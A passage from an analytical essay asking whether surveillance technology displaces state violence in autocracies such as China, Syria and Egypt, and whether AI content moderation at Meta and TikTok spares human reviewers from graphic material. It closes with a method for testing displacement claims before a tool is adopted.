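In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu give surveillance a larger part in their explanation. Governments tend to commit their worst violence when a mass movement is in the streets. If surveillance and censorship stop the movement from forming, that violence doesn't happen. Dragu and Lupu point to China, which has had no massacre of protesters on the scale of Tiananmen Square since 1989, and to Egypt, which has had nothing like the 2011 uprising since President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government expanded its monitoring of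 the internet.

Their argument rests on a game-theory model and a few examples, and Egypt is a doubtful one. In August 2013 Egyptian security forces killed at least 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo, and the authorities then jailed many thousands of people. Fear of another massacre could explain why so few Egyptians have protested since, even without surveillance.

In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has combined some of the world's most intensive surveillance with the detention of reportedly more than a million people, most of them Uyghurs. Former detainees have described torture. These detentions show that the government had not given up mass repression in favour of surveillance, though Dragu and Lupu's model does not cover them because they were not a response to a mass protest.

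### A test across dictatorships

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, checked directly whether dictatorships became less violent as they tightened digital control. They used scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate each country's politics every year. Their digital repression index combines six scores:

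- how much the government censors social media
- how closely it monitors social media
- how often it shuts down social media
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks political websites
- how many people use social media platforms that the government controls.

For violence, they used an index of torture and political killings by the government. They then compared yearly changes in dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, using in its simplest form the equation

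ΔV = a + b × ΔD

where ΔV is the change in a regime's violence score from one year to the next, ΔD is the change in its digital repression score, and a is the average change in violence when digital repression stays the same. If digital tools displaced violence, b would be negative. If governments merely added them to the violence, b would be about zero, and if the tools were a complement, it would be positive. Using changes instead of levels removes permanent differences between countries, such as North Korea always being more repressive than Singapore.

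Frantz and colleagues found that violence tended to rise in years when digital repression rose. The result held when they controlled for the government's technical capacity and how much people used online media, and when they left out civil wars and years in which a regime collapsed.

This finding and Guriev and Treisman's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical dictatorship's violence score falls by 3 points over a decade if it leaves its digital controls alone and by 1 point if it tightens them. Violence would fall in both groups while digital control spread, so a chart of the averages would make it look as if digital control were replacing violence. Yet the dictatorships that tightened control would be 2 points more violent than if they had not.

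The same study supports part of Dragu and Lupu's argument. In an average year, 58% of dictatorships faced at least one protest of 50 people or more. A one-unit rise in the digital repression index, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowered the chance of such a protest by 4 to 6 percentage points. If governments respond violently to a fixed share of protests, this would prevent roughly 7% to 10% of violent crackdowns. That would spare some people from being shot, but it is far too small to explain the declines in the table. The effect on violence could be larger if digital control mainly stops the biggest protests. But when Frantz and colleagues counted protests, instead of recording only whether any had occurred, they again found a fall of roughly 6% to 10%.

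### How far to trust it

The link between digital repression and violence is less solid than the study's confident conclusion implies. Both sets of scores come from V-Dem and depend on experts' judgement, and an expert who reads about a brutal year might mark a government down on everything. Frantz and colleagues tried other measures of violence, including ones based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and the link stayed positive, though its size varied widely. But yearly changes in V-Dem's violence index had a correlation of only 0.05 with yearly changes in the main alternative, so at least one of the two is a poor guide to the changes on which the test depends.

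The digital index has a similar problem. V-Dem's score for internet shutdowns correlated only weakly (0.15 and 0.27) with two independent counts of shutdowns. This may be partly because the counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Indian Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts consider the whole country.

Only one of the index's six scores directly concerns surveillance. Most of the rest measure censorship and shutdowns, which do not help police find anyone. A government that did no surveillance but turned off the internet before sending in troops would raise both its digital score and its violence score.

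The study also cannot show that digital repression causes violence. A dictator who hears rumours of a coup may order more monitoring and more torture in the same year. Frantz and colleagues found that a rise in digital repression predicted a rise in violence the following year, while a rise in violence did not significantly predict more digital repression. But the second estimate was also positive and very imprecise, so they cannot rule out that violence comes first.

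The data end in 2017, before cheap face recognition had spread widely and governments could use language models to sort through millions of private messages. Better tools could increase b by making victims easier to find, or reduce it if police stopped protests so early that they rarely needed force.

Frantz and colleagues use Egypt to illustrate the link. From 2016, the government put spying software on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. This is clear evidence that surveillance led to arrests, though the police might have arrested some of the 33 anyway. But human rights groups put the number of Egypt's political prisoners in the tens of thousands, so phone hacking can account for only a small part of the repression.

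Governments that are already violent seem to use digital repression the most. Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, compared 83 non-democracies and found that widespread internet and social media use was not enough to produce heavy censorship and surveillance. A history of violent repression mattered much more. His cases include Kazakhstan, which moved online quickly in the 2010s. When protests over fuel prices spread there in January 2022, the government cut off the internet, the president told troops to fire without warning, and more than 200 people died. The government's digital tools had not prevented the protests, and it still had troops to use against them.

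### What Chinese counties cut instead

Evidence from China better shows cause and effect because the government introduced surveillance in different places at different times. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* studies the Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If someone on a watchlist bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip.

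About 40 of China's prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu used a difference-in-differences design to compare how spending changed in the two groups, and estimated that counties with the system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A more cautious method, which compares counties that had spent similar amounts the year before, gave 3.6%. The true effect probably lies in between. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield itself, so the increase is not just the cost of the equipment.

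Police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, so Xu looked at political prisoners too. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Pilot counties then arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number of prisoners nearly doubled. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

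This is only about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. The count comes from a US congressional commission's database, which relies on human rights groups, so it must miss many cases. Xu argues that governments have a reason to make such arrests less visible. If arrests did become less visible in places with cameras, the real increase was larger than the recorded one.

Xu found that yearly security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more in counties with the first phase of the system than elsewhere. Surprisingly, welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less in those counties, and spending on agriculture by about 10 million less. Counties with the cameras later had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, though school enrolment did not change.

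Xu's explanation is that a government that cannot tell serious opponents from people who merely grumble has to keep everyone reasonably content. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a county has ten people capable of organising a protest. Jailing one person costs 50,000 yuan, while welfare that would keep the grumblers at home costs 1 million. If police can identify the ten, jailing them costs 500,000 yuan, and the county can cut welfare. If only one in four of the people they jail is an organiser, they must jail 40 people to catch all ten, which costs 2 million yuan, so welfare is cheaper.

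Here the cameras seem to have displaced spending on services, which was a much better use of the money. Balakrishnan similarly worried that lie detectors in India would replace proper detective work rather than beatings. Looking only for a fall in violence would miss the loss, because the people whose services got worse had mostly never been at risk of arrest.

Xu also suggests that early arrests may spare a government from having to use soldiers against a crowd later, but did not test this. Police in most Chinese counties rarely fired on crowds during these years, so even if the cameras had prevented all such shootings, the benefit in a typical county would have been small.

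### Targeted killing in Syria

Syria had far more violence for surveillance to displace. When the civil war began in 2011, most of the country's internet traffic passed through one state-owned company, so the government could monitor users or cut them off. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) used software to sort records of government killings into targeted ones, where the killers picked out the victim, and untargeted ones, such as deaths from shelling. More internet access was associated with more targeted killing, and places with little access suffered more indiscriminate violence. In an early version of the analysis, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one killing in four was targeted where access was full.

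A higher share of targeted killings does not show whether fewer people died, though it may suggest that surveillance led the government to replace indiscriminate violence, such as shelling, with targeted killings. Suppose the government kills 1,000 people in a province without internet, 10% of them targeted, and 400 in a province with it, 25% of them targeted. Each province has 100 targeted killings, but the one with internet has 600 fewer deaths. If the government instead killed 1,000 people in both, surveillance would have changed who died without reducing the number of deaths.

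In Syria, more people died when the internet was off. Gohdes reports in a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her 2023 book that the Syrian government timed its large shutdowns to coincide with military offensives. Those offensives would probably have happened even with the network on. The government decided where and when people had access, and it could have based that decision on the kind of violence it was already planning. Comparing connected and disconnected places therefore cannot give the rate at which surveillance replaced violence.

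Gohdes also found that digital surveillance made the most difference in places that informants could not reach. Some of the people security forces found there through their messages would otherwise have been fairly safe, while others might have died in the shelling of their neighbourhood. Gohdes told the EFF, an American digital rights group, that where the government provided internet access, it also arrested and tortured a higher proportion of people.

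Iran's government cut off the internet for about a week during the protests of November 2019, while security forces killed demonstrators. Gohdes concludes that the shutdown helped to hide the killing, and that national shutdowns worldwide are associated with more repression. Two of the six scores in the index that Frantz and colleagues used concern shutdowns, so this pattern may account for part of the link they found. A shutdown also prevents the government from reading its opponents' messages. Surveillance and shutdowns can therefore have opposite effects on the kind of violence a government uses, and a single index of digital repression cannot show this difference.

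### Fewer police, just as much control

Mass surveillance used to need huge numbers of people. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether face recognition changes this in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They used more than 28,000 contracts between Chinese public security agencies and face recognition companies, along with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

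Police bought more face recognition in the three months after local unrest, so a simple comparison would show the most unrest in the places with the most AI, even if the AI reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not how much face recognition the police bought in earlier years. Weather that usually brings unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest in places whose police had one standard deviation more AI, and about half the effect where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI that other public bodies bought, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference.

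A year after buying face recognition technology, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology had replaced some police work, and the government's control over protest had become stronger. The study measures unrest and hiring, so it cannot show whether the police became less violent.

Fewer patrols could mean fewer beatings, if most beatings happen when officers meet a crowd. But needing many officers can restrain a ruler, because they may not obey. East German security forces held back when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, and the government fell within weeks. A ruler who can do the same work with a few technicians and a small, loyal arrest squad has less reason to worry about disobedience.

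Newer research suggests that Chinese officials also use surveillance to get more work out of the staff they keep. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", each responsible for a small area, to check on households, settle disputes and report trouble. Grid workers often neglect these tasks, which can be tedious or risky. The sociologist Han Zhang and his team collected 51,611 government procurement contracts to study how cities monitor grid workers. According to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, an account of the work from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, grid workers must carry phones that track their location and must upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Cities that monitored grid workers in this way had significantly fewer protests.

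Here the technology makes human agents more effective instead of replacing them. Some of their work is harmless or even useful, as when a grid worker settles a dispute over unpaid wages that might have led to a protest. Others may report a neighbour, who then gets a visit from the police. Zhang measures the number of protests, which could fall in either case.

### When the effect wears off

Surveillance may not keep people compliant for long. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) uses two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and reassessed the risk of breaking rules. Adding more surveillance did not restore the initial increase.

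Xu's figures on political prisoners show something similar. The gap between counties with and without the pilot cameras had closed by 2017, five years after the last group of pilots finished. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that people had learned to hide. The gap could also have closed because arrests rose in the other counties too. The pilots were meant to demonstrate the cameras to the rest of China, and as more counties installed them, the comparison group would no longer have been free of surveillance.

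Each explanation has different implications for violence. If police had run out of people to arrest, arrests in the pilot counties should have fallen back towards their old level. Frantz and colleagues expected a similar pattern, in which violence rises and then becomes less necessary once opponents are in jail or afraid, but their long-run estimates did not show it. If people had learned to hide, the government would know less about them again, and might go back to cruder methods or to spending money on welfare. If the other counties had caught up, the extra arrests would be a lasting part of the system.

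## Does AI moderation spare people from harmful work?

Governments use software to search people's messages for signs of dissent. Social media companies use similar software to search posts for murders, rapes and child abuse, which might spare workers from having to look at those posts.

Content moderators, or reviewers, decide whether posts that users or software have flagged break a platform's rules. Most work for contractors, often in countries such as India, the Philippines and Kenya. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 700 to 2,000 cases per moderator per day, with less than 30 seconds for each. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, said the job meant looking at terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators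 in favour of AI*).

### How much harm the work does

The most careful study of moderators' mental health, *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Nearly four in five earned $30,000 a year or less. The moderators spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and two-thirds had handled material showing child abuse. On standard questionnaires, 48.5% scored high enough to suggest major depression and 25.9% high enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). On average, they had 13 unwanted memories of the material in two weeks.

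Questionnaires can overstate how many people are ill. Gauthier and colleagues also studied 19 moderators around Seattle and 26 people with similar pay and education who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Trained clinical interviewers assessed everyone. On the questionnaire, 26% of these moderators scored in the PTSD range, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19. The moderators still had worse mental health than the comparison group in the interviews. Three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26, and 58% had a history of major depression, compared with 27%.

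The interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, but that gap is weaker evidence than it looks. They rated symptoms only in people who had experienced trauma as defined by the American diagnostic manual, whose definition includes viewing such material for work. All 19 moderators qualified but only one of the 26 comparison workers did, so the other 25 seem to have been counted as having no symptoms.

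Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so people already prone to depression may have been more likely to take it. But the study could also underestimate the harm, since the moderators hurt most by the work may have quit before the researchers arrived.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, with at least $1,000 for each of more than 10,000 people. It also agreed to provide counselling, as RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes. RMIT also mentions 140 former moderators at one contractor who were diagnosed with severe PTSD. They had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya and were suing Meta, Facebook's owner, so they are unlikely to be typical. But even if severe PTSD is much less common among moderators overall, software that took over reviewing the worst material could do a lot of good.

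### What Meta and TikTok have changed

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years more advanced AI would take on work "better-suited to technology", such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content". People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta also said it would rely less on outside contractors, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says have included Accenture. Meta defended the change mostly by citing accuracy, and said little about sparing reviewers beyond the phrase about graphic content.

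In June the Financial Times reported that large language models had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted them to handle more than 90% of requests for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta said that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The 90% is a share of review requests, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents it as a share of staff.

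Accounts differ on when the models' share reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives no year, and Hutchinson treats half as the current share in June 2026.

The 2026 date fits Meta's own statements better. In May 2025, Meta was only "beginning to see" language models outperform people in some policy areas, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). It was still testing more advanced models that December, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, and in March 2026 it said it was experimenting with them. But 2025 is still possible. Meta was already using language models that year to remove posts from review queues when it was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation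 pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, and those posts may count towards the half. If they do, the figure is a poor measure of how much harm moderators avoid, because taking a harmless post out of the queue doesn't spare anyone a graphic video.

TikTok has also been cutting moderators. Elton reports that it announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds in London, when the moderators there were about to vote on union recognition. Some later took legal action accusing TikTok of union-busting, which the company denies. In July 2026 TikTok announced 300 job cuts in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, and The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026) reported another round that September.

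TikTok says automated systems made more than 97% of its 188 million video removals in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves roughly 5 million removals that involved a person, and the total excludes videos that reviewers watched and left up.

Some of the lost jobs may have moved elsewhere. RMIT notes that TikTok's Dublin plans mentioned "business partnerships", which could mean more outsourcing. In *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026), the journalist Dan Israel describes platforms turning to AI while shifting part of the work away from Ireland and Spain. If reviewers in other countries now watch the videos that Dublin reviewers used to watch, the harmful work has moved to other people.

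Policy changes may also explain some of the cuts. In early 2025, before it announced the new AI systems, Meta stopped automatically scanning for every kind of violation and focused on the most severe. That would have reduced the number of reviews even without better software, and probably made the remaining ones more unpleasant.

### How exposure can rise as reviews fall

Suppose a company's reviewers look at 1,000,000 posts a month, 10% of them graphic, and each reviewer gets through 1,000 posts a day. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways the company could use AI. An exposure is one person looking at one graphic post.

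| What the company does | Posts checked | Posts people review | Share that are graphic | Exposures | Exposures per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| AI clears half the posts, all harmless | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20% | 100,000 | 200 |
| AI decides 90% of posts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 40% | 40,000 | 400 |
| AI decides 90%, and the company checks three times as many | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 40% | 120,000 | 400 |

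In the last row, exposures to harmful posts rise by 20%, even though the company could truthfully announce that AI makes 90% of its decisions and that people do 70% fewer reviews. Exposures rise because the company checks more posts and because AI sends people the harder ones. If people review 10% of posts and 40% of those are harmful, total exposure rises whenever the company checks more than 2.5 million posts.

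Whether the AI in the last row caused that rise depends on how many posts the company would have reviewed without it. If users posted three times as much and the company would have hired enough people to review it all, the AI prevented 180,000 of 300,000 exposures. If the company would have stuck to a million reviews, the AI added 20,000. The second seems more likely, since platforms have been reluctant to hire even the reviewers they need. But the other two million posts would then have gone unchecked, and many more users, including children, might have seen the graphic ones. Preventing that could justify 20,000 more exposures among reviewers, though the reviewers would be harmed for other people's benefit.

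Meta plans to use AI to clear harmless posts from the queue, which fits the second row of the table, and to take over repetitive graphic reviews, which fits the third. But in December 2025 the company said it would focus people on the "most sensitive and difficult" areas, which include child abuse. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American centre that collects them in the last quarter of 2025. If a person looked at even one in ten before Meta sent it, that would be 260,000 exposures in three months.

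How much distressing content each moderator sees may matter as much as the total. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes a survey in which moderators who saw such content every day had significantly more psychological distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who were hardly worse off than those who saw it less often. If daily exposure caused the difference, spreading the same videos thinly across many people would do less harm than giving them all to a few.

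Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of exposure to harmful material and PTSD or depression. Few people in their samples spent more than about four hours a day on such material, perhaps because employers limit it, so the study could easily have missed an effect. It also cannot show what would happen to someone who spent a whole shift on cases too hard for AI.

A company could protect its remaining reviewers by giving them other work for most of the day. In the last row of the table, keeping each person to 100 exposures a day would take 1,200 days of staff time a month, but the reviews fill only 300, so reviewers would spend three-quarters of their time on other work. A company that is cutting moderation staff to save money is unlikely to do this. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian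 in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" were left, some with half to two-thirds of their former staff. That doesn't prove that anyone is seeing more graphic material, since some of these teams may not review it.

### Making the material easier to look at

Companies can also change what reviewers see, as Facebook does by letting moderators blur images or remove the colour. Lewitzka and colleagues tested both options in a simulated moderation task. They randomly assigned 309 people recruited online to judge the same 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, blurred or in greyscale. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. The groups also had similar numbers of unwanted memories while reading something unrelated afterwards.

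The researchers then let 365 other people choose a format. About 70% chose the original images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blurring or greyscale believed it had helped them, but their mood and anxiety changed no less than anyone else's. They also found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because sensitive people are more likely to want protection.

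Few of these participants had ever worked as moderators, the task was short, and real moderators see videos and far worse images. Lewitzka and colleagues also used a fixed amount of blur. In an earlier experiment they describe, people who could adjust the blur with a slider were in a better mood afterward than people who saw the images unblurred. In another study, moderators felt more positive after two weeks with greyscale images and less positive after two weeks with blurred images, which frustrated them. Neither change reduced their negative feelings.

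The results for text and video are also mixed. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that rewrites hateful comments in milder language and lets moderators see the original if they need it. Participants rated the comments as less hateful but did not feel better or less tired. *HateBuffer* also cites work in which turning video into a cartoon seemed to reduce negative emotions. These tools are cheap and probably worth offering, but the evidence so far gives no reason to think that blurring an image protects moderators as well as not showing it to them.

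### The people who train and test the AI

A model learns to recognise a beheading from examples that people have labelled. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions, according to heise online, so the new systems depend on work that has already caused earlier reviewers some harm. RMIT cites a 2023 Time investigation which found that contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling extreme material used to train an earlier version of ChatGPT.

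Labelling could still be much less harmful overall than reviewing, because one label can help a model judge millions of posts, while a reviewer's decision settles only one. Suppose workers label 50,000 graphic images, and the resulting model takes over 1,000,000 reviews of graphic posts. The displacement rate is then 1,000,000/50,000 = 20 reviews avoided per label. If labelling an image is as harmful as reviewing one, the break-even rate is only 1. This is the best argument that AI moderation can reduce exposure, but it gets weaker if new kinds of abuse, changing rules and slang force the company to keep collecting labels.

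The company also has to check the model. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it, and to keep evaluating it afterwards. These checks will require people to look at some graphic posts. If they rechecked 2% of the 3,000,000 posts in the example, and 10% of those were graphic, that would add 6,000 exposures. Meta should still do the checks, because without them nobody would know if the model had started to fail.

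Other workers test chatbots by trying to make them produce harmful material, which is known as red-teaming. RMIT describes an AI trainer for Meta whose work on safety tests meant "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". Gauthier and colleagues think such work carries risks similar to those of moderation, though they did not study it. AI moderation is not to blame for all of this harm, since companies would need to test their chatbots even if people still did all the moderating. But when a company uses the same model for its chatbot and for moderation, some of the harm from testing should be counted as a harm of AI moderation.

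Labellers and testers usually work for different contractors than moderators do, so a platform can report fewer moderators while the number of people looking at violent material stays the same.

### Wrong removals and missed abuse

AI can harm users by removing posts that broke no rules or leaving up posts that did. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in late 2025, but people produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports about 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter. According to Particle News, these made up roughly one in ten removals.

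If Meta cut all of these mistakes by the 13% it reports for its new models, about 46 million a quarter would remain. The number could rise if AI lets the company check more posts. Checking three times as many posts with a 13% lower error rate would produce about 2.6 times as many mistakes (3 × 0.87).

Meta's test results are more favorable than its employees' accounts. In June, insiders told the Financial Times that the company was introducing the models too fast and that the models still removed or hid harmless posts. In November, employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They said the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta responded by citing the same test results as in June and said that users could still appeal.

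Meta and its employees could both be right, because an average can improve while results get worse in some languages or on some subjects. Employees who deal with complaints mostly see the failures, and some may fear for their own jobs. But Meta chose the tests and the average, and it would have to publish results by language to answer the criticism properly.

Critics worry most about the abuse that AI misses. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*, Burne (2026) reports a former trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential. Harrison Dupré cites her publication's finding that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. In *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, APC warns that cutting safety staff could put people at risk in countries where online hatred has led to violence.

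APC's own examples, however, come from a time when Meta relied more on people. When anti-Muslim riots broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people who could review posts in Sinhala, the majority language. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre AI reviewer might have caught more incitement in Sinhala than two people could. AI moderation should be compared with the human moderation that Meta would actually pay for, which has been very poor in many countries.

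Better software can also protect users. Violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% of Facebook views to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, which Meta credits to adjustments to its detection technology. Because Facebook has so many users, that small change would have spared people a very large number of unpleasant views. A company could protect users without sparing reviewers, or the reverse.

### What dismissed reviewers received

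Moderators differ from most people a new tool is supposed to help because they earn wages from the harmful work. A suspect loses nothing he wanted to keep when a lie detector replaces a beating, but a moderator replaced by AI loses her wages, even though she is spared the disturbing videos.

TikTok offered dismissed staff in Dublin a lump sum that included a month's pay for each year of service, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The company was also creating 320 new posts, but about 300 workers would go overall. Someone with two years' service would get two months' pay from that part of the offer, which helps with rent during a job search but does not treat depression or PTSD, which can last much longer.

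In Barcelona, the contractor Telus dismissed 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended, and agreed a package with the main unions. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a smaller union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the dismissals, calling them retaliation for exercising workers' rights. More than half of the dismissed workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. In Kenya, more than 1,000 people who labelled data for Meta lost their jobs in February 2026 when Meta abruptly ended a major contract, according to RMIT.

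Moderators employed by contractors are in a weak position to ask a platform for more support, because the platform does not employ them. Any counselling they get through the job may end with it, while the platform keeps the models it trained on their decisions. The Financial Times reported that Meta expects its shift to AI moderation to save billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the shift. Even a small share of such savings could pay for years of treatment for former moderators.

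Dismissed moderators are fighting to get their jobs back even though the work can be harmful. Many would have no better job to go to, and unemployment can also damage mental health. Some were coping well. In Seattle, more than half of the moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues studied earned at least $90,000 a year, and they might reasonably accept some distress for that. Others may want the job with shorter exposure to disturbing material, better pay and proper care. Arguments for replacing moderators with AI tend to leave out these improvements, which a company that can afford to build its own AI models can also afford.

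Even with good pay and therapy, the job would still be harmful. It would be better if nobody had to watch a child being abused, so AI should take over this work where it can do it well. Saving the dismissed workers from future harm does not settle what the company owes them.

### What companies would have to publish

Meta regularly reports how often users see posts that break its rules and how many posts it wrongly removes. It does not report how much graphic material its reviewers look at, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table above is closest to the truth. To show that AI has displaced harmful work, a company would need to publish:

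- how many graphic posts people opened each month, starting well before the new AI arrived, and including people at contractors and those who label data or test models
- how many each reviewer saw in a day, with a separate figure for the most exposed tenth
- how many posts the company checked in total, and how many it would have sent to people under its old rules
- how many reviewers it uses, directly or through contractors, and in which countries
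- wrong removals, missed violations and successful appeals, by language
- reviewers' mental health when they start, during the job and after they leave, and how many former reviewers receive treatment.

Counting exposures should be easy, because companies already track what each moderator reviews to measure speed and accuracy. The third figure is harder to get because it estimates something that did not happen, but a company could apply its old rules to a random sample of posts and count how many would have gone to people. Health records are sensitive, so independent researchers would have to collect them in a way that prevents employers from identifying anyone.

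Companies already publish some information about moderators when governments require it. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms report every six months on their moderation, including the staff they assign to it and the training and support those staff get. Meta (2025) published one of these reports for Facebook, covering the first half of 2025. Meta also describes the qualifications, language skills, training and support of the people who moderate content for Türkiye. Regulators could add figures on moderators' exposure to harmful content to these reports without creating a new system.

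They would also need to decide what counts as exposure. A company could lower its figure by defining "graphic" narrowly or by leaving out blurred images, which experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues suggest can be just as distressing. It could also check fewer posts, but then its users would see the violence instead.

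## How can a displacement claim be checked before adoption?

Buyers can best check a displacement claim before they sign a contract, while they can still refuse. They can ask whoever makes the claim how much the abusive practice will decline, by what date, and what result would justify abandoning the tool. These questions are less useful after adoption because some decisions are hard to reverse. For example, a platform that has already dismissed its reviewers cannot easily undo that if exposure to graphic material turns out to have risen.

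### Putting the claim in writing

A hypothetical police force wants to adopt live face recognition, which it says will cut stop-and-search. It carries out 20,000 searches a year and expects to scan a million faces. The table shows how the force could word this promise so that an outsider can test it.

| | A promise nobody can test | A promise somebody can test |
|---|---|---|
| Old practice | Indiscriminate stops | Searches not based on specific intelligence, 20,000 last year |
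| Displacement | Far fewer of them | 4,000 fewer a year, or 1 for every 250 scans |
| Break-even | Scans are harmless | A search is 250 times as bad as a scan, so 4,000 fewer is the minimum |
| Rival measure | None considered | An order to end such searches, without cameras |
| Who stops, and when | Officers will adapt | The street crime unit, from 1 March |
| What ends the programme | Regular review | Fewer than 4,000 searches displaced after a year |

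The count has to begin before the tool arrives, because a tool can change what officers record as well as what they do. It should cover several years, since a practice that is already declining, as New Jersey's jail numbers were before bail reform, will make any new tool look effective. Somebody outside the force should also count, for example by surveying young men about how often officers search them, because a force's own records may not be enough, as New York's unreported stops show. The count should include vehicle searches in case officers move from searching pedestrians to searching drivers.

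Writing down the displacement rate often exposes a weak claim before anyone spends money. If the force expects 300 arrests a year from the cameras, each arrest would have to prevent about 13 searches. The force may have a reason to believe this, for example if officers search hundreds of passers-by who match the descriptions of a few wanted men. If it doesn't, it should instead defend the cameras as a way to catch offenders. The force should also repeat the calculation with a sceptic's weights. Someone who thinks a search is only 100 times as bad as a scan would want 10,000 fewer searches, half of the total.

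The rival measure matters because a chief constable could order officers to stop searches that are not based on intelligence. If that order alone would prevent 4,000 searches, the cameras should be credited only with any further searches they prevent. The force may reasonably argue that officers would ignore the order unless they had something to use instead, and a pilot can test this.

Chimney-sweeping machines had little effect for decades, partly because the masters who adopted them had no deadline to stop using climbing boys. A tool adopted without such a deadline is likely to add to the old practice instead of replacing it. A police force can therefore show good faith most convincingly by giving something up in advance, such as the street crime unit's budget or the unit's authority to search without a supervisor's approval. Officers may need to use both methods for a few months, but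 the overlap needs an end date.

Before it collects any data, the force should decide what result would end the programme, while nobody knows whom that threshold will embarrass. The contract should also expire unless the city council votes to renew it, so that delay doesn't keep the tool in use. A threshold gives officers a reason to manipulate the count, perhaps by recording searches as conversations, which is another reason for an outside count.

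These checks take time, and a small force buying a mild tool could reasonably do fewer of them. If a tool does very little harm, even a tiny displacement rate is enough to offset it, so a rough estimate will do. The full procedure makes most sense for tools that are intrusive, expensive or hard to remove.

### How American tobacco law tests replacement

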